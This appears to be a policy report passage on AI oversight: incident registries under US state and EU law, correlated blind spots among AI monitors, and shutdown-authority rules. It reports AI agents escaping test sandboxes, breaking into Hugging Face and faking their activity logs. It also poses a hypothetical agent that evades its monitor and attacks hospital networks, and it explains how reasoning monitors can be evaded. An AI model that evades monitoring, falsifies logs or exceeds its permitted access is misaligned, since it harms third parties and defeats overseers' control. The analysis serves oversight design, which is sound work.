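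Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could do both by paying into a common fund, with an outside body appointing the auditors and paying them from it. Two teams per developer might then be enough, with one replaced every couple of years. Both could use the same basic tests, but each would add some of its own. This would cost more than the present arrangement and take staff from other safety research. It would also need a law, because a developer that joined voluntarily could withdraw after the first unwelcome report.

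## Registries and incident reports: records that one decision can end

An outside body can appoint evaluators only to developers it knows about, so someone has to keep a registry of frontier developers or models. Like a car register, it lists what exists and who is responsible for it. If the same office collects incident reports, it also has a record of what has gone wrong. One report of an agent escaping from a test looks like a mishap, but similar reports from four companies in a month would suggest a shared fault. An evaluator inside one of those companies would see only that company's report.

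### The federal duty that ended with one signature

The US government began collecting such information after October 2023, when President Biden's executive order made developers report their largest training runs, including planned ones, to the Commerce Department. Developers also had to report how they protected the weights and how their models performed in safety tests, and anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

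The main loss was early warning. Developers had to report unusually large models, so officials could have learned of one months before its release. It is hard to say how well this worked, because the requirement lasted less than 15 months and the government never published the reports.

Trump replaced the order with a new one and an action plan that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes as deregulatory. The paper adds that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI has a mandate to collect AI incident reports. Federal officials now depend largely on information that developers volunteer.

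### Three states and the European Union

Three states have filled part of the gap with statutes, which a governor alone cannot revoke. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers have been able to register since 10 November. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. In Europe, the AI Act has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025.

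The table compares the two best-documented state laws, the RAISE Act and SB 53, with the European AI Act. The final text of the RAISE Act comes from New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, and SB 53's reporting rules come from the copy at Counsel Stack. The European entries come from the AI Act and its code of practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
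| Registration | None | Developers with revenue above $500 million, every two years | Notice of each model within two weeks |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who reads the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
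| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | A list of the models |
| Who pays for the office | The state | Large developers, through a levy | The EU |

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

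New York's registry covers companies more than models. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its names, offices and main owners. It must also name three people whom officials can contact, which is sensible in case one can't be reached. The act does not require a list of the developer's models, so officials may not know which models exist, though the new office can ask for more information.

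Europe has the closest surviving equivalent of Biden's duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will, so officials can learn about a model while it is still in training. But the duty is aimed at models meant for the European market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points out that tools companies build purely for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

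The American laws are weakest against smaller companies. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fines reach $1 million per violation in California, according to O'Melveny, a law firm, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money could fail to report an incident without risking these fines.

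Nobody outside the Californian government knows how many incident reports it has received. The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The number may be very small. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports.

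### The incident that nobody had to report

California's law did not produce a report on the Hugging Face break-in either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

The threshold for reporting is high. California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

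The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. California could reasonably have argued that this was deception and that the exclusion didn't apply, though it would still have had to show the higher risk of catastrophe.

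A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office, but a frontier model breaking into another company is not trivial. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A simple amendment would require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's systems, even if it began in a test.

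Confidential reports would still not reach other developers. Anthropic searched its own test records only because OpenAI had disclosed its incident publicly, so a private filing to the state would not have prompted the search. In CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru says the company reviewed 141,000 logs and traced its three break-ins to test environments that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. KQED notes that California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no law in force requires AI developers to tell the public about an escape.

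Both states let members of the public, as well as developers, file reports, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert officials before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. However, the offices are required to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the rest.

### One incident in four systems

Imagine that a developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model in all three states and in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that one of their own coding agents, running on that model, has evaded its monitor and broken into hospital networks in Chicago and Lyon to get more computing power. The agent shut down other programs to free up capacity, and a patient in Lyon died after doctors lost access to test results.

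| Deadline | Who must hear | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or a public safety agency | 24 hours, because other patients are still in danger |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York | 72 hours |
| 11 March | EU AI Office | Ten days for a death, under the code of practice |
| 16 March | California | 15 days |

Illinois's law adds another report. The developer's staff would have to write all these reports while still trying to contain the agent. The duplication has some value, because New York would be notified 12 days before California's deadline and could warn other governments, though it is not required to. The reports may also conflict, because New York and California allow but do not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more. New York might therefore keep a first guess that the report to California contradicts.

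If a nurse had noticed the fault in time and nobody had been hurt, the duty to report the incident to California and New York would depend on whether the agent's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would judge that first, and would have an incentive to decide that it did not. If the model had also been a prototype that the company used only internally, the European duty would probably not apply either. Perhaps no government would then hear about the incident, even though the agent had behaved in the same way.

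The incident might still appear in a routine filing. Large developers have to send California and New York regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers need New York's agreement to use a different schedule, but they can set their own in California, according to a rule quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A developer that did not assess the incident would have nothing to summarise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

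### If an office loses its staff or its powers

An incident office can fail unnoticed. If it lost most of its staff, developers would still have to file reports, but the reports would pile up unread. New York has partly protected its new office, DIGIT, by making large developers share the cost, so a tight state budget is less of a threat. But DIGIT is starting small. Its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, came in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California gave the job to an existing office that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. That office has experienced staff, but AI reports may have to wait during a bad fire season.

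New York's attorney general, Letitia James, offers some backup. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced a dedicated team on 17 November. DIGIT is required only to consider passing reports to her, so her team might never see one that DIGIT overlooked. Her office can also get information without going through DIGIT, because it runs a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

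Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, is a greater danger because it could end all three state records at once. Spangler reports that Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order alone cannot overturn those laws. A court would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to override them.

OpenAI proposed a milder version in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint would write state laws including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and pre-empt the states. Developers would have one set of rules, and a statute would be harder to undo than Biden's order. But the United States would again have only one official record, and an administration can, without asking Congress, weaken the office that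 keeps it, as one did when it changed CAISI's mission.

California and New York each let a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident reports. New York then requires developers to send it a copy of every report when they send it to the federal authorities, but California does not. If a later president revoked the federal rule, California would have a gap in its records for the years it had relied on that rule, whereas New York's would be complete. California could prevent this gap by copying one sentence from New York's law, although Congress could pre-empt that requirement too.

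The European record would survive any of these American decisions, but officials in Washington or Sacramento would find it a poor substitute because they have no right to read it.

### How the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

Computer security has already had a scare of this kind, over Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Before CVE began in 1999, security companies often gave the same flaw different names, so customers could not easily tell whether one company's patch fixed the flaw another company's scanner had found. CVE gives each flaw a number that everyone can use. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw that left a large share of the world's secure websites open to data theft in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160.

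More than 400 software makers, research groups and public agencies can assign these numbers, but one contractor, the US nonprofit MITRE, maintains the central list. In 2025 one customer, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, paid for it. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, a MITRE vice-president warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day and that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and emergency response. If the contract had lapsed, old records would have remained online, but MITRE would have stopped adding new ones, which were arriving at about 40,000 a year.

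CISA extended the contract that night for 11 months. It later said the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money. That is not reassuring, because it means an administrative problem alone brought the catalogue within a day of stopping.

Several alternatives appeared within weeks. Members of CVE's board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had been planning for a year, to broaden the catalogue's funding and remove what they called a single point of failure. A computer emergency team in Luxembourg launched GCVE, a system in which organisations assign numbers without a central authority. In May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a European database that a 2022 law had already required.

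These projects reduced the dependence only a little. The foundation could not take over the catalogue while MITRE held the contract and the CVE trademark. The European database took much of its content from CVE, so any interruption to CVE would soon have affected it too. GCVE could have kept issuing numbers if MITRE had stopped, which makes it the most useful backup of the three, provided enough organisations adopted it. The alternatives also risked bringing back the confusion of the 1990s, when the same flaw could have several names. GCVE and the European database limited that risk by listing existing CVE numbers beside their own.

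### Shared numbers and spare copies

AI incident records would be harder to recover than the CVE catalogue. Anyone could download CVE, so many organisations already had copies when the contract almost lapsed. California and New York, however, exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The exemptions make sense because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and developers would write less frankly if their reports were published. But if a state office that collects these reports closed and its files disappeared, the developer might have the only full copy of a report.

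The states also have no equivalent of a CVE number. If California's and New York's yearly summaries each counted three incidents, the total could be anything from three to six, and the anonymised summaries might not show which. Rost describes a similar problem with the software that American courts use to predict reoffending. States use different tools, so no single failure can compromise the whole system, but no national body monitors the tools and the states do not share data on how well they work.

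*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes to solve this with a government clearinghouse that receives every report and sends it to specialists in the relevant danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The clearinghouse would make patterns much easier to spot, but it would also recreate the arrangement that ended in January 2025 unless other offices kept copies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This is a better first step because it needs no new law and lets each state keep its own record. The first office to receive a report could give the incident a number, which the developer could quote in every later filing. Officials could then count each incident once, and closing any one office would not erase the whole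 record.

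## AI monitors that share the same blind spots

An incident can reach a registry only if someone notices it, and at the leading developers an AI model is increasingly the first to check for problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that continuous monitoring, which people would not accept for their own work, is feasible for AI agents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both exploring it. In early 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models, to check almost everything its internal coding agents did. However, OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests that went wrong in July.

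A developer worried that one monitor will miss something can easily add more, but how much this helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same things.

### Many monitors, one signal

A monitor can read only an agent's actions, or it can also read the reasoning the agent writes before acting. An agent that deletes a file leaves the same trace whether it is tidying up or destroying evidence, but its reasoning may reveal which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the two approaches in 13 kinds of test. In some, the researchers changed something in a model's surroundings and checked whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

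Many monitors rely on this signal because it is so useful, which means they could all fail together. In their report for the AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Models might do more of their reasoning in internal calculations instead of text, or store memories in a form that people cannot read. They are also getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour, which undermines audits. The report's likelihood ratings are judgments, and "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will occur before AI fully automates AI research.

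UK AISI is less pessimistic about today's systems. Its May 2026 summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing techniques "largely work well" for them. In a personal comment on the report, lead author Jordan Taylor calls current oversight "not great, not terrible" and says developers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave. The 25 experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether monitoring actions alone could prevent serious harm.

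By September, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast links this to recurrent depth, a technique that leaves less legible traces of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI also says that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors in tests that instructed them to try, but it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

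OpenAI noticed this loss because it measures how readable its models' reasoning is, and it has published many of its tests so other developers can do the same. The institute warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some losses could go unnoticed.

A single training mistake can also make the reasoning that monitors read less reliable in several models. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training, against its own policy. If a developer rewards innocent-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI found no clear damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agreed, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern. If there had been damage, adding more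 monitors that read the same reasoning would not have protected against it.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each monitor misses a harmful action with probability *p*. A share β of these misses has a common cause that blinds every monitor at once, and the rest happen independently. With *n* monitors, the probability that all of them miss the action is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>

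The first term covers misses that share a cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. Engineers use much the same formula for backup equipment such as emergency generators.

Three monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions will all miss the same action 0.0125% of the time (0.05<sup>3</sup>) if their misses are independent. If one in ten of each monitor's misses instead has a cause that affects all three, the rate rises about 40-fold, to 0.51% (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045<sup>3</sup>). Adding a fourth monitor affected by the same cause only lowers the rate to 0.50%.

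The table gives the expected number of misses in a million harmful actions:

| Monitors | Independent | 10% of misses shared | 50% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7,025 | 25,625 |
| 3 | 125 | 5,091 | 25,016 |
| 4 | 6 | 5,004 | 25,000 |

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term, so the total miss rate can never fall below βp. In this example, a developer with three monitors could cut the miss rate to 0.26% by halving the shared part, a far larger reduction than adding any number of similar monitors would achieve.

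A developer can estimate β by planting known harmful actions. If it plants 10,000 and each of three monitors misses 500, all three would miss about one of the same actions if their errors were independent. If all three miss the same 50, roughly a tenth of each monitor's misses are shared. This estimate may be too optimistic, because planted examples are often easier to spot than real ones. The formula also simplifies, since some causes affect only two of the three monitors.

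### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI monitors existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The theory assumes that programs written independently will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

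Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes show how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two must lie either in the same direction or in opposite directions. More than one programmer remembered only one of these possibilities. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and programs from different universities shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the instructions,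 which earlier use had helped to correct.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original experiment covered one problem, with mostly inexperienced programmers, and the paper concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

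Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases.

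### Errors that AI models share

Two models that are both right most of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common, so researchers look at how their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in more than 350 models, using multiple-choice questions and a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

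In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They grouped the models by accuracy, compared each one with models from other developers in its group, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

They also asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards agents that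 resemble it, which is a problem for a developer that uses its own models to monitor one another.

Newer studies express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

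Kohli's figures may exaggerate the problem, because the study counts the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If a sentence is ambiguous, nine models could share a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar weakness. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, but a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper is more useful for its list of possible causes, including overlapping training data from the internet, similar training on human feedback and similar designs.

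The most relevant figures for monitoring come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well the leading models chose the better of two answers, using a general dataset and a safety dataset. On the general dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

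| Judges | Effective number, general dataset | Majority correct, general dataset | Majority correct, safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

None of these studies measured how often several monitors miss the same harmful act by an agent, so they don't give β directly. But for two monitors, β is roughly the correlation between their misses. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok on the general dataset. If monitors built on such models overlap as much when they watch agents, the 50% column in the table above is a better guide than the 10% column.

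### Several monitors are still better than one

Extra monitors still help when their errors are correlated, but they help less. If 10% of misses are shared, three monitors together miss about a tenth as many harmful actions as one does. If half are shared, a second monitor prevents nearly half the misses, but a third prevents almost no more.

Ron and colleagues also found that majority voting reduced failures. They took a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

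Much of that gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared the same mistake, and voting offered little protection against shared mistakes.

Kohli's results look less encouraging, since the best single judge roughly matched the panel of nine on one dataset and beat it on two others. But a developer may not know in advance which judge is best for a new kind of problem. Kohli's panel also decided by majority, which lets several weak judges outvote a good one. Monitors can instead be set up so that any one of them can trigger a review, in which case adding another cannot increase the number of misses.

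Using several monitors also produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, one monitor raises 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, while three independent monitors together wrongly flag nearly 30,000 actions. Staff who review them all may start to dismiss alarms, and if every alarm pauses the agent, most pauses will be mistaken. A sensible compromise is to let a single alarm trigger a closer look, and to pause the agent automatically only when the possible damage is severe or two monitors agree.

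### Making monitors fail differently

Diversifying by using a model from another company seems to help less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' general dataset, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). A developer would also have to send confidential records of its agents' work to a rival.

A small open-weight model is a more promising addition. The errors of small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. The developer can also run such a model on its own machines, so the records stay inside the company. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and part of the low correlation probably reflects the many mistakes that only they make. Adding them improved the majority vote on the safety dataset, but on the general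 dataset the vote was still below that of the best three models. They are better suited to raising an extra alarm than to overruling a stronger monitor.

Training a capable monitor on different data would directly address one of the suspected causes. But it would be very expensive, and much of the world's useful text is already in every large model's training data.

Using a different signal may therefore be better than using a different model. Monitors that check only actions would keep working if written reasoning became unreadable, though they are weaker when a harmful action looks innocent. Monitors could also examine a model's internal calculations. According to Taylor's summary, developers are starting to use simple versions of this method in some products, but advanced versions are not ready for critical uses. Both alternatives currently work less well than reading the reasoning, so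 a developer has to invest in them before it needs them.

Taylor and colleagues recommend using several of these methods together and keeping the most informative signals out of training. If a developer trains a model until a monitor stops flagging it, the model may have learned to avoid being flagged instead of learning to behave well. A second monitor can reveal this only if it uses a signal that the developer did not train against and that would not fail for the same reasons. To keep that signal useful, the developer has to avoid using it to correct the model, though doing so may be tempting when a release is near.

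Developers can also choose models that are easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, and can nearly match its ability. OpenAI calls the slight loss of ability and the extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company will be reluctant to accept these drawbacks if its rivals do not.

People are the most independent monitors available, though they also share blind spots. By Kohli's measure, human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Human review is also slow and expensive. To save money, many arrangements show staff only what an AI monitor has flagged, so staff can correct false alarms but cannot catch anything the monitor missed.

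Having staff review a random sample of unflagged actions would partly fix this. If they read 1,000 of every million actions, they would probably notice a harmful behavior that appears in one of every hundred. But they would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any particular action, so sampling offers little protection against a rare but disastrous one. For a short list of dangerous steps, such as changing access rights or switching off a log, requiring a person's approval every time would be safer. This would slow the agents down, but the decision to involve a person would no longer depend on an AI model noticing that something is wrong.

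## Central control or many controllers: what the cases show

A person's approval makes a good backup for an AI monitor because people and models tend to fail for different reasons. Few of the safeguards around frontier AI have a backup like that, as eight cases show:

| Case | What was single | How it failed or could fail | Backup | Does the backup share a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and alerts at OpenAI | One software store behind many sandboxes; one group at a time deciding whether tests continued | Staff saw warnings in May and June 2026 and let the tests go on | Hugging Face's own detection system | No, but it worked only once the attack had begun |
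| Commerce Department letter | One official's signature | Two Anthropic models went offline worldwide | The courts | No, but the order ended before any court ruled |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One cabinet secretary, relying on the developer's own switch | The secretary acts too readily or never, or the agent runs on someone else's machines | Data centre operators, network carriers, the power supply | Yes, someone has to find the agent first |
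| Cloud providers | A few companies, several with stakes in their customers | A provider keeps quiet, or an outage stops the monitoring | Other providers, the developer's own records | Often, for example if all alerts go to one cloud |
| Chip controls | Nvidia's signing key | Theft, loss or a government order | Inspectors who count the chips | No |
| Outside evaluators | The developer's permission | Narrow scope, missing data, redactions | Other evaluators | Yes, the same developer admits them all |
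| Registries | One executive order | Its revocation ended federal reporting in January 2025 | Three state laws and the EU's AI Act | Partly, since Congress could override the states |
| AI monitors | The reasoning that models write out | The reasoning becomes unreadable or misleading | Monitors that check actions, other companies' models, people | Partly, since leading models make similar mistakes |

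Most of these backups either depend on the same thing as the safeguard they support or arrive too late. The developer also matters in most rows, even where another body holds the formal power. Adding another office helps little if the developer's records are incomplete.

### Silent failures and wrongful actions

The cases differ most in how people find out that something has gone wrong. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, customers noticed that evening, and members of Congress soon asked questions. People harmed by a wrongful stop know about it and have good reason to complain. But if an office stops reading incident reports, or a monitor can no longer follow a model's reasoning, nobody complains, because outsiders see what looks like a month without incidents.

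Safeguards that can fail unnoticed need backups and regular tests. A developer can plant a harmful action to see whether a monitor catches it, and a regulator can file a mock incident report to see whether anyone replies. Adding a second evaluator mostly adds expense and delay, but adding a second minister who can switch off a model by letter creates another way for a model to be stopped wrongly. Bodies that can act wrongly therefore need limits instead, such as an expiry date on their orders and someone else who can overturn them.

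Some mechanisms can fail either by blocking permitted use or by allowing forbidden use. Under chip licensing, for example, a lost signing key would stop chips that should run, while a thief with the key could keep forbidden chips running. Designers have to decide in advance which of these failures is more acceptable when the system breaks.

### Three parties and one switch

Suppose a regulator, an independent panel and a compute provider can each order a model's shutdown. Each fails to act in 10% of real emergencies and orders a wrongful stop in 2% of false alarms, and they decide independently. The results depend heavily on how many of them have to agree:

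| Rule | Missed stops | Wrongful stops | Parties to capture to force a stop | Parties to capture to block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 10% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0008% | 3 | 1 |

If any one party can stop the model, the group misses an emergency only when all three fail (0.1<sup>3</sup>). But one party is also enough to stop the model wrongly, which happens in 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup> of false alarms. Under the two-of-three rule, the group misses an emergency when exactly two parties fail (3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9) or all three do.

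The two-of-three rule is the only one that makes both errors less likely than they are with a single official. False alarms may also greatly outnumber emergencies, which would make the any-one rule look worse. With 50 false alarms for every emergency, the any-one rule would cause about three wrongful stops per emergency, whereas the two-of-three rule would cause one for every 17 emergencies.

If *k* of *n* parties must agree to a stop, forcing one requires capturing *k* parties and blocking one requires capturing *n* − *k* + 1. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, each takes three. With *n* fixed, raising *k* makes a stop harder to force but easier to block, so making both harder requires more parties. A country that fears ministers will punish a disfavoured company should choose a higher *k*, and one that fears the industry will win over its regulators should choose a lower one.

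Assuming that the parties err independently is optimistic. In June, for example, several parts of the US government may all have relied on Amazon's report. If half of each party's wrongful stops come from a shared cause, such as a mistaken report that all three believe, the all-three rule leads to wrongful stops in about 1% of false alarms instead of 0.0008%. Shared causes also weaken the any-one rule. If they account for half of each party's failures to act, nobody acts in about 5% of emergencies, by the formula used for AI monitors.

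Agreement also takes time. If the three parties need one hour, six hours and two days to decide, the model keeps running for one hour when any one of them can stop it, and for two days when all three must agree. A two-day delay would have been too late at Hugging Face.

A combined rule would avoid the worst of these errors. Any one party could pause a model for 72 hours, but two would have to agree to keep it offline longer. Only 0.1% of emergencies would then pass without any pause, and only 0.12% of false alarms would lead to a long wrongful stop. However, 5.9% of false alarms would still lead to a short wrongful pause, and in 2.7% of emergencies the pause would end too soon unless another party changed its mind within the three days. The rule would also have to stop one party from repeatedly renewing the same pause.

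### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens a bank's website, it looks for a certificate, a signed statement that the site really belongs to the bank. Companies and public bodies called certificate authorities issue these statements. Browsers trust hundreds of them, directly or indirectly, and in 2011 almost any of them could vouch for any website without anyone else's agreement. Although the system had many controllers, each was therefore a single point of failure for the whole web, and an attacker could choose the weakest.

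DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder entered the outer part of its network on 17 June 2011, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report on its investigation of the breach. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July produced the first false certificate. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the break-in.

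It had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. Attackers had used that certificate for weeks to place themselves between Google and roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, before someone posted it publicly on 28 August. The attackers probably intercepted or redirected the traffic and may have collected passwords.

DigiNotar could not reliably tell what it had signed. It generally kept its logs on the same servers as its certificate software, and the intruder, who had full administrator rights on those servers, tampered with the logs. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, so nobody could safely trust any certificate from the affected servers. Browser makers were justified in removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, but this also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The loss of trust disrupted Dutch government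 services that used DigiNotar's certificates, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported.

### Public logs that check the authorities

The breach helped prompt the creation of Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, which works as follows:

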